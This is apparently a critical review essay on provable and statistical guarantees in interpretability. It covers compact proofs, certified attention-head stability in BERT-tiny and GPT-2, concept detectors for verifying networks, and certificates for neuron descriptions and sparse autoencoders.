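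The paper states that none of this gives a useful bound for the whole model. One reason is that the share of performance the reconstructions preserve falls from over 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last, so there would be little to prove even without worst-case assumptions. Another is that the explicit formula for interactions covers only the layers of neurons, not attention or normalisation. The paper calls the bounds for a single layer of neurons non-vacuous, but the evidence it cites is the average share of the largest feature, which is not a bound.

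### Does a tighter bound mean a better explanation?

Gross and colleagues suggest using the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound together as a measure of how well we understand a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider compact proofs promising, because they meet many of the criteria that philosophers of science use to choose between theories. One of these criteria is that an explanation should be hard to vary, which they define as a trade-off between fitting the data and being simple. (Jaburi is also one of the authors of the group-network study, so this is not an outside endorsement.)

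The tightness of a bound can't measure understanding on its own, because running the network on every input gives a perfect bound and requires no understanding. Across all the proof strategies for the number networks, those that used more of the interpretation gave looser bounds because they simplified the network more.

A fairer test is to compare networks under the same kind of proof. Gross and colleagues did this for proofs that treat the attention scores as a single pattern. Networks whose scores were closer to a single pattern tended to have better bounds, but the relationship was weak. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the quality of the approximation explained 41% of the variation between networks. By their fitted line, a network whose approximation was one standard deviation better than average would have a bound only about 2.6 percentage points higher.

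The bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. For the same network and explanation, approximating the direct path at low rank gave a proved accuracy of either 63.3% or 0.0003%, depending on which result from linear algebra bounded the remainder. So a weak bound can mean that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or only that nobody has found the right inequality.

The right inequality may also not exist. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation, at least none that a human could follow, of why random errors don't build up from layer to layer. A description of the network could then be correct and complete, but every short worst-case proof based on it would still be vacuous. I think this is the most serious objection to using bounds as a general measure of understanding. Larger networks also have more layers in which errors can build up.

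### Typical-case guarantees

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees about the typical case, citing *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a 2022 paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu. The idea is to treat unexplained errors as independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. If 100 independent errors are each +0.1 or −0.1, a proof has to allow for a sum of 10, but a heuristic argument can use a figure closer to 1, which is the typical size of the sum.

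Such an argument would not give a sound bound, because it can't rule out an input on which the errors all point the same way.

The number networks offer a small test of the idea. Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four remainder matrices with random values drawn from the same distributions, and the largest error in the attention scores averaged 1.31, compared with the real figure of 1.85. The random estimate is much closer than the worst-case limits of 7.94 and above. But it is too low by about four times the standard deviation between random trials, so a guarantee that relied on it would have been wrong.

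The extra error was concentrated among larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suspect that this comes from the training data. When the largest number is high, the second-largest tends to be further below it, so the network can tolerate more noise there. If so, the remainders had some structure, and a heuristic guarantee would have to be revised once someone noticed the pattern.

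## Attention heads in BERT-tiny and GPT-2

Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one small architecture. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply a general method to attention heads in pretrained language models as large as GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. They ask whether a head keeps its attention pattern when the input changes slightly. For a network's first layer, they get most of their answers from closed-form bounds. For deeper layers they rely on sampling, and their appendices show that those answers aren't proven.

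### Three questions about a head

An attention head computes two vectors for each token, a query and a key. To score one token against another, it takes the dot product of the first token's query and the second token's key, then divides by a constant. As in the number networks, the head then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. Researchers count layers and heads from 0, so head 0.10 is the eleventh head in the first layer. BERT-tiny has two layers of two heads.

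Every token enters the network as a vector, its embedding. The input region in most of the tests contains everything within ε of one sentence, meaning that each coordinate of each token's embedding can change by up to ε, and all of them can change at once. For one head and one query token, Zhang and colleagues ask three questions about this region:

- Does the same token get the largest weight throughout?
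- Do certain tokens always keep at least a given share of the attention? In most tests this is the single most-attended token, and the required share is 0.2.
- How far can the entropy of the weights move? Entropy is −Σ s·log s, which is 0 when one token gets all the attention and log n when n tokens get equal shares.

These can have different answers for the same head. If the weights are 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11, a tiny change can swap the top two tokens, while the original favourite easily keeps its share of 0.2. On 30 prompts whose last token repeats the first, with ε = 0.001, Zhang and colleagues certified the top token of head 0.5 on 47% of prompts and its attention share on 90%. With ε = 0.002, they certified the top token of head 0.10 on 73% and its share on all 30, but its entropy passed their test on none. (They write that the other ten heads in the layer pass all three tests. Their table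 shows two of those ten with top-token rates of only 43% and 27% at ε = 0.001.)

### Keeping the query-key product

An ordinary zonotope can't represent an attention score exactly, because the score multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Take a single coordinate and a single noise term α between −1 and 1. Let the query be 2 + α, and let two tokens have the keys 1 + 2α and 2α. The scores are

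score 1 = (2 + α)(1 + 2α) = 2 + 5α + 2α²

score 2 = (2 + α)·2α = 4α + 2α²

The first token's score ranges from −1 to 9 and the second's from −2 to 6. These ranges overlap, so they don't determine which token gets more attention. But the first score minus the second is 2 + α, which is always between 1 and 3, so the first token always gets more. A zonotope can't represent α². It would replace 2α² with 1 + ε₁ in one score and 1 + ε₂ in the other, where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent noise terms, and the computed difference would range from −1 to 5.

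A polynomial zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus weighted products of noise terms, so it can store α², and the two copies of 2α² cancel. A constrained polynomial zonotope can also include equations that the noise terms must satisfy, such as the rule that attention weights add up to 1.

The question about the top token needs no such equation. The largest score always gets the largest weight, so it is enough to compare scores. For each rival, Zhang and colleagues write the rival's score minus the favourite's as a quadratic function of the noise terms,

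c + Σ aₖαₖ + Σ Hₖₖαₖ² + 2 Σ Hₖₗαₖαₗ (with k < l in the last sum)

and bound each term separately:

upper limit = c + Σ |aₖ| + Σ max(0, Hₖₖ) + 2 Σ |Hₖₗ|

A square is never negative, so a negative Hₖₖ adds nothing to the upper limit. If the upper limit on every rival's lead is below zero, the top prediction stays the same throughout the region. In the example, the rival's lead is −2 − α, and the upper limit is −1. The bound isn't exact, because the terms may not all reach their maximum at the same point. On a small transformer with 16-dimensional embeddings, it was within 0.5% of the worst value an attack found.

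In the first layer of BERT-tiny, the attention scores are exactly quadratic in the embeddings. GPT-2 normalises each embedding before computing queries and keys. Normalisation isn't a polynomial operation, so the enclosure needs extra noise terms for GPT-2.

Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two adjustable linear enclosures for the same product in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also aims to bound the product more tightly, and warns that the standard linear relaxation may be too loose for real-world models.

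### Weights that add up to one

To show what the sum rule can do, Zhang and colleagues use three tokens whose weights have these ranges:

s₁ from 0.5 to 0.7  s₂ from 0.3 to 0.5  s₃ from 0.2 to 0.4

Without the rule that the weights sum to 1, s₁ and s₂ could both be 0.5. The largest possible value of s₂ − s₁ is then 0, and the proof that the first token keeps the largest weight fails. With the rule, the weights must equal their lower limits of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which already add up to 1, so s₂ − s₁ is −0.2.

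The example is artificial. The usual lower limit on a token's attention weight combines that token's lowest score with every other token's highest score. If these lower limits add up to 1, the scores can't vary, and the upper limits must equal the lower ones.

With limits from this formula, the sum rule never helps identify the top token, because the candidate top token can always be at its lower limit and another token at its upper limit, with the remaining attention fitting within the other tokens' ranges. The rule doesn't help with a single token's share either. It matters when the question concerns two or more tokens together. Suppose three scores each range from −0.5 to 0.5. Each weight is then at least 0.155, so without the rule, the lower limit for two of them together is 0.31. The third weight is at most 0.576, so the rule raises that limit to 0.424. The rule also helps with entropy,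 whose upper limit is often the trivial log n without it.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve this kind of problem exactly. They prove that a weighted sum of attention weights reaches its minimum with each score at the top or bottom of its range. After sorting the n tokens by their coefficients in the sum, it is enough to check n + 1 combinations of these ends. No method that uses only the separate score ranges can give a better bound, so any further improvement has to come from relationships between the scores, like the α² that cancelled above. On a small attention model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, with ε = 0.03, replacing CROWN's softmax bound with this calculation raised the share of certified images from 20.3% to 77.8%.

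### The duplicate-token heads of GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two names occurs twice and the correct continuation is the other name. It labelled heads 0.1 and 0.10 duplicate-token heads because they attend from the second occurrence of a name to the first. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences of this type and tested whether each head's top token at the second occurrence stays the same.

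| Head | Attends to the first occurrence, unperturbed | Certified at ε = 0.0005 | At ε = 0.001 | At ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 31 of 60 | 47% | 7% | 0% |

The striking difference between heads 0.10 and 0.1 is partly visible without perturbation, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as "invisible to single-input inspection". Head 0.1 fails on 24 of the 60 unperturbed sentences, which already shows that it is a much less reliable detector of duplicates. But these failures can't fully explain the difference, because head 0.6 fails even more often and the method certified it on 47%.

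A rate of 1.7% also doesn't prove that head 0.1 is unstable on the other 59 sentences. The bound may have been too loose, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a counterexample search for these heads. Across all layer-0 heads of GPT-2 small, on other text, the bounds were close to the search results at ε = 0.001, so I'd guess most of the failures reflect real instability.

They also certify groups of heads by requiring every head in the group to keep its top token. The pair of duplicate-token heads passes on one of 60 sentences, which follows from head 0.1's result. Heads 0.3 and 0.4 pass together on all 60 at ε = 0.001. A group certificate establishes only that each head's top token is stable, so it doesn't establish that the heads form a circuit. A head that always attends to the first word of the sentence would also pass.

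### Certified rates, and why CROWN does worse than IBP

The table gives the share of cases in which each method certified the top token. The last column gives the share in which a search found no counterexample, and a sound method can't certify a larger share.

| Model and layer | ε | New method | CROWN | IBP | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, layer 0 | 0.002 | 96.2% | not reported | 94.4% | 99.4% |
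| BERT-tiny, layer 1 | 0.002 | 92.5% | 51.2% | 3.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 2 | 0.001 | 27.1% | 4.2% | 21.9% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 0.001 | 13.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 83.1% |

The samples are small. The 480 cases for each of the first two layers of GPT-2 small come from five sentences, and the layer-2 results come from one. GPT-2 medium took about 45 minutes per sentence.

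CROWN normally gives tighter bounds than IBP, but it collapses on GPT-2. An attention score in GPT-2 is a sum of 64 products, one for each coordinate of the query and key. CROWN relaxes each product separately, whereas the method that Zhang and colleagues call IBP multiplies the query matrix by the key matrix before taking absolute values.

For example, let the query be (x, x) and the key (y, −y), with x and y between −ε and ε. The score is xy − xy = 0. Multiplying the matrices first gives this exact value, but bounding the two products separately gives a range of −2ε² to 2ε². Bounding them separately never gives a smaller error than multiplying first, and its error grows with the number of input coordinates. In small models, CROWN compensates by handling the linear part of the score better, but with 768 coordinates per token the quadratic part dominates.

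This "IBP" therefore differs from ordinary IBP, which bounds the queries and keys first and then multiplies their ranges. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, ran IBP and CROWN on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with the standard library auto_LiRPA and got the opposite order, with CROWN tighter than IBP. Both methods bounded how far a head's output can move in a given direction when every token vector it reads changes by up to 0.1% of its length. CROWN's bound was typically too high by 8% of the range over which the output actually moves, while IBP's was too high by about seven times that range.

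### From one layer to the next

To bound a head in layer 1, one first needs an enclosure of everything that layer 0 can produce. Passing a constrained polynomial zonotope through all of layer 0 adds a great many noise terms and a lot of error, and when Zhang and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, they could certify nothing in layer 1. They therefore treat everything before the head as a single function f and approximate it by its slope at the original sentence x₀:

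f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + J·(x − x₀)

The Jacobian J contains the derivative of every output of f with respect to every input coordinate. Multiplying each column of J by ε gives the weights of one noise term. All tokens share these noise terms, so changes that affect several tokens in the same way can still cancel. For eight tokens in GPT-2 small, J has 6,144 columns, and Zhang and colleagues keep the 128 largest. A remainder has to cover the other columns and the error from treating f as linear.

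The results are proofs only if the limit on this remainder, the linearisation error, is sound. A sound limit requires knowing the largest change in the derivatives anywhere in the region. Zhang and colleagues compute the derivatives at 30 points, take the largest change they find and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. This amounts to a counterexample search, and no fixed safety factor can turn its result into a sound upper limit.

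They chose the factor by trial and error. In a related test, they used the same approach to certify GPT-2's next-token prediction, with a sampled limit on how far the final layer can move. With a factor of 1.5, an attack changed the prediction for two certified cases. Raising the factor to 2 removed both false certificates but lowered the certified share at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%. After that, attacks found no false certificates in 450 tests of outputs on BERT-tiny and GPT-2. This is decent evidence that such certificates are usually right, but it is the same kind that testing examples provides.

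Zhang and colleagues argue that their method is sound because they also have a closed-form limit on the remainder. On a small four-layer transformer, that limit was 75 to 2,000 times larger than their sampled estimate, which they take as a sign that the estimate is conservative. But the gap doesn't show this, because an estimate far below a valid upper limit can still be lower than the true remainder. The closed-form limit also wouldn't certify much in practice. In the deepest layer it was 125 at ε = 0.005, while normalisation keeps the values it applies to between about −2.6 and 2.6 before a learned rescaling.

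As written, the formula also uses a single noise term for each token's whole remainder vector, so the enclosure would be unsound even with exact limits on the individual errors. Suppose the errors in two coordinates can each be as large as 0.1. One shared noise term covers the errors (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1) and the line between them, but not (0.1, −0.1). If a key depends on the difference between the two coordinates, the shared term cancels and the calculated error is zero, although the actual error could be as large as 0.2.

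Some certificates in the published tables appear to be false. In the last layer of the four-layer transformer, at ε = 0.005, the method certified the top token in 85% of 40 cases, but the search found counterexamples in 20%. If both figures cover the same cases, at least two certificates are false.

The CROWN and IBP rates for deeper layers have the same weakness. In the BERT-tiny comparison, both methods start from the sampled enclosure of layer 0, and the GPT-2 comparison presumably works the same way. IBP without the sampled enclosure would have failed, because its ranges after BERT-tiny's normalisation step were around 10¹⁵ wide.

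Layer 0 needs no sampled remainder, and its top-token rates stay below the search results, as they should. The other two questions give stranger results for GPT-2. At ε = 0.001 the method certified the attention share in 95.4% of cases, but the property survived the search in only 89.0%. At ε = 0.005 the figures are 85.4% and 44.8%. The average certified range for entropy is also narrower than the range observed in the search. Zhang and colleagues comment that the attack breaks the property in cases where their method certifies it, which a sound method rules out. Either the two columns measure different things or there is an error. One possible source of error is a step that finds the extremes of score differences with a local optimiser, which can miss the true maximum. Anyone relying on the duplicate-token result should recompute it independently first.

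### Sound bounds on single heads

Ataei tried using a verifier, CROWN, to bound the remainder instead of sampling it. On single GPT-2 layers with one token perturbed, CROWN's bounds were typically more than 100 times too large.

Ataei traces this to the way CROWN bounds one operation at a time. If a vector of 768 coordinates can move a distance of at most ρ, the squared changes in its coordinates sum to at most ρ². A method that bounds each square separately has to allow ρ² for every coordinate, or 768ρ² in total, even though only one coordinate can move the full distance at a time. He proves that every relaxation of this type adds up separate maxima in this way, whatever slopes it uses. On GPT-2, the size of this effect was a very good predictor of where CROWN would be loosest.

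His own method handles all the products in a head together by optimising over a single large matrix that represents them. In the test with 0.1% changes, its bounds were too high by about 0.9% of the output's range, compared with 8% for CROWN. With 1% changes, they were too high by 10%, and CROWN's by 217%. His bounds are sound and allow for rounding error. They take about 22 seconds per head for five tokens, while CROWN takes a fraction of a second. The matrix also grows with every token.

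He also shows that finding a head's true worst case is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the query and the keys can all vary within boxes. This rules out a fast exact method for the general case unless P = NP. With a fixed query, an exact solution takes a fraction of a second on GPT-2.

His results on dominant tokens look much worse than those of Zhang and colleagues. One token's lowest possible score exceeded every other token's highest in only two of 6,480 cases. But this test compares separate score ranges, so it ignores the fact that the scores share a query. His cases also come from all 12 layers, and he perturbs each head's normalised input tokens, so he doesn't have to propagate any bounds through earlier layers.

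### What the region contains

Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between BERT-tiny's 30,522 token embeddings. The closest two differ by 0.030 in their most different coordinate, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. A radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is therefore 3% to 7% of the distance needed to swap one token for another in the closest pair, and 1% to 2% for a typical token. They report no such figures for GPT-2, so the percentages apply only to BERT-tiny.

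The only text in such a region around a BERT-tiny sentence is the sentence itself. Every other point is a vector that no text produces. The certificates can still be informative about attacks that edit embeddings directly, and if a head's target changes within such a tiny region, the head favored its original target by only a small margin. But they are no evidence for the claim an interpretability researcher would care about, that a head attends to the earlier copy of a name in whatever sentence the name occurs.

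For layer 0, that claim can be checked exactly, without a relaxation, because a token's query and key depend only on the token and its position. Each score therefore depends on just two tokens and two positions. For a given name at two given positions, one could compute the head's score for the earlier copy, then the score for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens at every other position, and check that the copy always scores highest. This would take very little computation and would cover every sentence with the name in those positions. The claim would probably have exceptions, but they would be real tokens that someone could inspect. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ataei reports this calculation, although Ataei notes that his exact methods also cover lists of permitted token substitutions.

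Deeper layers mix information between tokens, so a region that contains different texts has to be much larger. Zhang and colleagues built such a region for BERT-tiny from five paraphrases of a sentence, all with the same number of tokens. It contains the points reached by starting at the average of the five and moving towards or away from each one, and in some places it is 3,500 times wider than the small box. Both layer-0 heads passed nearly every test in the small box, but in the paraphrase region the top token was certifiable in 43% to 57% of cases for one head and 0% to 57% for the other, depending on the paraphrases. These results are more informative than those from the small box, although most of the paraphrase region still consists of mixtures that aren't sentences.

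In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) build regions from synonyms. For each word, they take the smallest convex set that contains the embeddings of all its synonyms, so the region includes every combination of replacements. They study sparse autoencoders and transcoders rather than attention heads. A sparse autoencoder does for one layer what a crosscoder does for many, and a transcoder imitates a layer's neurons in a similar way. Researchers often interpret the features of these networks in place of the original neurons. Ladner and Althoff use a verifier to bound how far these networks can deviate from the model.

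For GPT-2, the gap was considerable and grew in later layers. The deviations found by attacks also grew in those layers, so loose bounds aren't the only cause. Training the autoencoder for layer 6 on the verifier's sets reduced the proved limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the top 20. Some of that instability may come from GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the sentences tested.

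Ladner and Althoff found that enclosures became too loose through the attention layers, so they ran sample inputs through the model and took the convex hull of the resulting activations at each layer. The bounds are sound for the hull given to the verifier, but an unsampled combination of synonyms may produce activations outside it. They plan to rule this out by proving that the output of each layer stays within the set used for the next, but at layer 6 the current set is about five times too small for that.

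### Stable heads and inert heads

If a head's top token provably never changes, Zhang and colleagues count this in the head's favour for the duplicate-token heads but against the head in their pruning experiment.

The experiment uses a transformer with 1,218 parameters and two heads per layer, trained to find a marked token among six. It does this perfectly, even after either of the two heads being compared is removed. Measured by gradients, the loss is about 50,000 times more sensitive to head 1 than to head 0, so a common rule would remove head 0. Head 1 is also more stable, with certificates proving that its top token stays constant in 97% of cases at ε = 0.02, compared with 72% for head 0. Zhang and colleagues conclude that head 1 is inert and head 0 follows the content of the input, so they remove head 1.

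The network without head 1 kept 100% accuracy under attack, while the network without head 0 dropped to 90%. When the experiment was repeated with 20 random starting points, the two rules disagreed on eight of the networks at ε = 0.05, and removing the stable head was better each time. Across all 20 networks, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% with the rule that removes the stable head and 78.5% with the gradient rule.

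The accuracies are all multiples of 10%, so each network was probably attacked on only ten inputs, and many of the differences amount to a single input. The explanation is also shaky, because on unperturbed inputs the supposedly inert head puts 38% of its attention on the marked token, while the head that supposedly tracks it puts only 26% there. The choice also didn't depend on having certificates, because the attack results give the same ranking without any bounds. At ε = 0.05, an attack changed the top token 3.7 times as often in head 0 as in head 1.

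A constant top token is equally consistent with a head that reliably detects duplicates and a head that ignores the input. Telling them apart requires moving the duplicate and checking whether the head's attention moves with it. The duplicate never moves within the small boxes around a single sentence, so they can't distinguish the two.

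## Claims about human concepts, where the input region is not given

A proof that a neuron detects curly fur would have to cover all images with curly fur and all images without it, but nobody can specify either set. Earlier sections used substitutes, such as a ball around one picture or an on/off pattern in the hidden layers. Researchers have tried two ways to bring the concept itself into the claim. Some train a second network to recognise the concept and use its outputs as the definition. Others estimate how often the claim holds instead of trying to prove it for every input.

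### A trained detector as the input condition

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied a network from the carmaker Audi that takes a camera image and computes where the car should go next. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends strongly to the right. No practical formula over pixels describes images of such roads, so they trained a detector to classify whether the road bends this way.

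The detector doesn't read the image itself. It reads the activations v in one of the last hidden layers of the Audi network. The detector's answer and the steering output both depend on the image only through v, so the verifier can ignore all the earlier layers. It searches for

a v in S with detector(v) = yes and output(v) = far left

where S is the set of values that v may take. If there is no such v, no image with activations in S can produce this combination. The layers after v contain only ReLUs and batch normalisation, which is a linear rescaling once training is over, so an exact solver can handle them.

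How useful the proof is depends on the choice of S. Allowing every v is sound but far too permissive. Abstract interpretation can give a smaller sound set by passing the full box of pixel values through the earlier layers. But with that input box, Cheng and colleagues always got counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without any texture. They therefore ran the training images through the network and recorded each neuron's smallest and largest value. These ranges are not sound bounds, because a new image can produce values outside them. A monitor has to check every image while the car is driving and warn when this happens.

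Separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose, so in some cases Cheng and colleagues also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. With data from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved the claim about steering to the far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends to the right, and they suspect this is a limitation of the network itself.

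The theorem is about the two networks. If v is in the recorded set and the detector answers yes, the output is not far left. This supports a claim about roads only if the detector is accurate. A yes on a straight road just makes the proof cover an unnecessary image, but a no on a bend leaves out an image the proof should cover. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image shows the bend and the detector answers no, and describe the result as a guarantee with probability 1 − γ.

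This number can be misleading when the concept is rare. Suppose 2% of images show a strong right bend and the detector misses a tenth of them. Then γ is 0.2% and the guarantee is 99.8%, although the proof doesn't cover the missed bends. If the detector always output no, every proof would succeed and the guarantee would still be 98%. The share of bends the detector misses would be more informative. Cheng and colleagues don't report either figure for the Audi network.

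For some concepts, they could hardly build a detector. Their detector for vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They suggest that the late layers have discarded information that the steering output doesn't need.

### Detectors that share the network's mistakes

One could test "this neuron fires only on curly fur" in the same way, by training a fur detector on a hidden layer and checking whether the neuron can fire when the detector detects no fur. The dangerous mistake is now a false positive, because the proof doesn't cover images in which the detector detects fur.

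The proof may also be circular. If the neuron is in the layer that the detector reads, the detector could copy it and output yes exactly when the neuron fires. The proof would then succeed for any neuron, and all the evidence about fur would have to come from checking the detector against labelled images. A detector that uses many neurons is less circular, but it still relies on the network's own representation of the image.

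Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, give an example of such a shared mistake. They used CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, to supply concepts for a ResNet18 image classifier with ten classes. They represent a concept such as "wheels" by a vector q, the average of CLIP's embeddings of several captions that mention wheels. A learned linear map then translates the classifier's last hidden activations w into CLIP's space as z = Mw + d. "Wheels" counts as stronger than "ears" in an image if z points more in the direction of the first vector than of the second:

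z · (q_wheels/‖q_wheels‖ − q_ears/‖q_ears‖) > 0

The left side is a linear function of w, so this is a claim about a direction in the hidden layer. A solver can check within seconds whether it holds for every w in a box that the classifier labels "truck".

The classifier labelled one photograph of a plane as "ship". CLIP labelled the plane correctly when given the image directly, but as "ship" when given the translated activations. A proof that uses this map could therefore confirm that the classifier detects ship-like concepts whenever it outputs "ship", even when the picture shows a plane. Mangal and colleagues state that their verification is sound only relative to the concept map. Their boxes, like those for the Audi network, come from the activations of known images.

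A separate detector that reads the image would avoid the shared layer. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes such "specification networks", for example one trained to recognise stop signs, and suggests that certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply them. The verifier must then bound two complete networks from the pixels onwards, which brings back the loose bounds that Cheng and colleagues avoided. The detector may also report the concept in meaningless images.

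### Statistical guarantees for neuron descriptions

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) defines a concept as a function c(x) that gives the probability that the concept is present in image x. Human annotators or another model can supply the values. A description of a neuron is then good if c is similar to the neuron's activation by some measure, such as the share of images on which the two agree.

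One can only measure similarity on a sample of n images. Yan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured similarity is close to the true one for every concept on a candidate list at once. This requires a finite list and images drawn independently from the distribution of interest. For agreement, the largest possible error is

r = √( ln(2·|C|/δ) / (2n) )

where |C| is the number of concepts on the list. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, r is about 2.3 percentage points. The concept that scores best in the sample is then at most 4.6 points worse than the best one on the list. If no concept on the list describes the neuron well, this guarantee still holds, but the winner is a poor description.

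A description can also be poor despite high agreement, as one of their simulated cases shows. A rare concept is present in 0.1% of images, and the neuron fires on 5% of images, including 90% of those with the concept. I calculated the margins below from their formulas for a single concept, 95% confidence and a sample of 10,000 images. Such a sample should contain about 500 images that make the neuron fire and about ten that contain the concept.

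| Measure | Question | True value | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often do neuron and concept agree? | 95.1% | 1.4 points |
| Precision | When the neuron fires, how often is the concept present? | 1.8% | 6.1 points |
| Recall | When the concept is present, how often does the neuron fire? | 90% | 43 points |

Precision and recall are the statistical versions of "only" and "all". Accuracy has by far the smallest margin, but a neuron that never fired would be even more accurate, at 99.9%. A tight guarantee for accuracy therefore provides very little information about a rare concept, and a tight guarantee for recall requires many more images that contain the concept.

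Yan and colleagues also propose a way to report several plausible concepts instead of one. They resample the images 100 times, pick the best concept each time, and keep the most frequently picked concepts until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. Their theorem gives a minimum probability that this set contains the right concept, if that concept is on the list of candidates and beats every other by a fixed margin. But the proof treats the runs as independent, when they all resample the same images and an unlucky sample could skew them all. The formula also differs between the theorem and its proof. The sets still help show how much a description depends on the sample, but I wouldn't rely on the stated probability.

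### Testing a description on generated images

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests descriptions of neurons on new images. The method crops the images that activate a neuron most to the regions the neuron responds to, then groups similar crops. It uses CLIP to propose concepts for each group and an image generator to produce new pictures for each concept. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do.

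For neuron 162 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18, this process suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the first and 0.98 for the second, so Ji and colleagues accept only the second. This is an improvement on stopping at the most activating images, which had suggested both.

A rate of 0.98 is good evidence that the neuron fires on most generated pictures of curly coats, but not that it fires only on them. By definition, about 1% of ordinary images exceed the threshold, which is about 500 of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard photo collection. If fewer than 500 of the 50,000 show curly coats, the neuron must also fire on something else. The rejected concept is also relevant, since its rate of 0.26 is 26 times the rate for ordinary images.

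Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86.3% across a ResNet-50, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method. But they discard concepts with below-average rates and then average the rest, which automatically raises the result. Without the verification step, their rate was 72.9%.

The test also depends on how well generated pictures match the network's normal inputs. The rate was 75.5% for a network trained on satellite images and 84.4% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated pictures looked quite different from aerial views.

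### What certificates for sparse autoencoders cover

Sparse autoencoders rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features, which researchers then label with concepts. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) offer a certificate for sparse autoencoders that gives an upper limit on the language model's average loss on new text from the same distribution. The limit holds with a chosen probability. Like the crosscoder proofs discussed earlier, the certificate uses the features to bound performance, and it doesn't concern their labels.

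They replace one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and allow only features that appeared in a calibration sample. The limit is then

model's loss ≤ loss with the restricted reconstruction + average change in loss from reconstruction + Δ·η

Here η is the share of new texts that need a feature outside the calibration sample, and Δ is the largest amount by which the loss can vary. Mixing every prediction half and half with a uniform guess keeps Δ finite. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits. Adding an allowance for the sample of 10,000 texts brings the total to 7.92 bits.

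The model's measured loss is about 5.3 bits, and a direct statistical bound without the autoencoder is 5.5. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that using the autoencoder makes the bound worse. They use it to test whether its reconstruction preserves enough of the model's behaviour to give a bound better than the 17.0 bits of uniform guessing.

This test is easy to pass. At layer 20 the certificate passes, although the model with the reconstruction predicts the same most likely next token as the original only 36% of the time. At layer 4 the two match 0.8% of the time, and no amount of evaluation data would bring the bound below 17.0 bits. Passing the test therefore rules out a very poor reconstruction, but it doesn't show that the reconstruction is faithful, let alone that any feature is labeled correctly.

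Ladner and Althoff compute sound bounds on individual features over a box around the activations that several paraphrases produce at one word. A feature's pre-activation is a weighted sum of these activations, so interval arithmetic gives its exact range. At layer 6 of GPT-2, about 74 of the 24,576 features were active on the original sentence, while 8,433 could be active somewhere in the box. The other 16,000 or so are provably inactive throughout the box.

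Each of the 8,433 features fires at some point in the box, so this time the large number does not come from a loose relaxation. But the box also contains combinations of activations that may not come from any text.

Their test compares the features' separate ranges, and only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stay in the top 20. Bounding the difference between two features directly would be exact for each pair and might prove that more features stay.

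Other work on sparse autoencoders measures stability without proving it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) estimates the probability that a feature stays active when someone paraphrases the text. In autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, rare features tend to be close to the cutoff and drop out more easily. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searches for input changes that disrupt the features.

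### Every input in a region, or most inputs from a distribution

These methods give different kinds of guarantee:

| Work | What the result covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Every v in the recorded set for which the detector answers yes | Bends that the detector misses, and images outside the set |
| Ladner and Althoff | Every point in a box of activations | Texts whose activations lie outside the box, and what a feature means |
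| Yan and colleagues | Average similarity over a distribution, with stated confidence | Rare inputs, and inputs from another distribution |
| Ji and colleagues | A measured rate on generated images, without a formal guarantee | Whether the neuron fires on other things |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | Average loss over a distribution, with stated confidence | Individual texts, and what a feature means |

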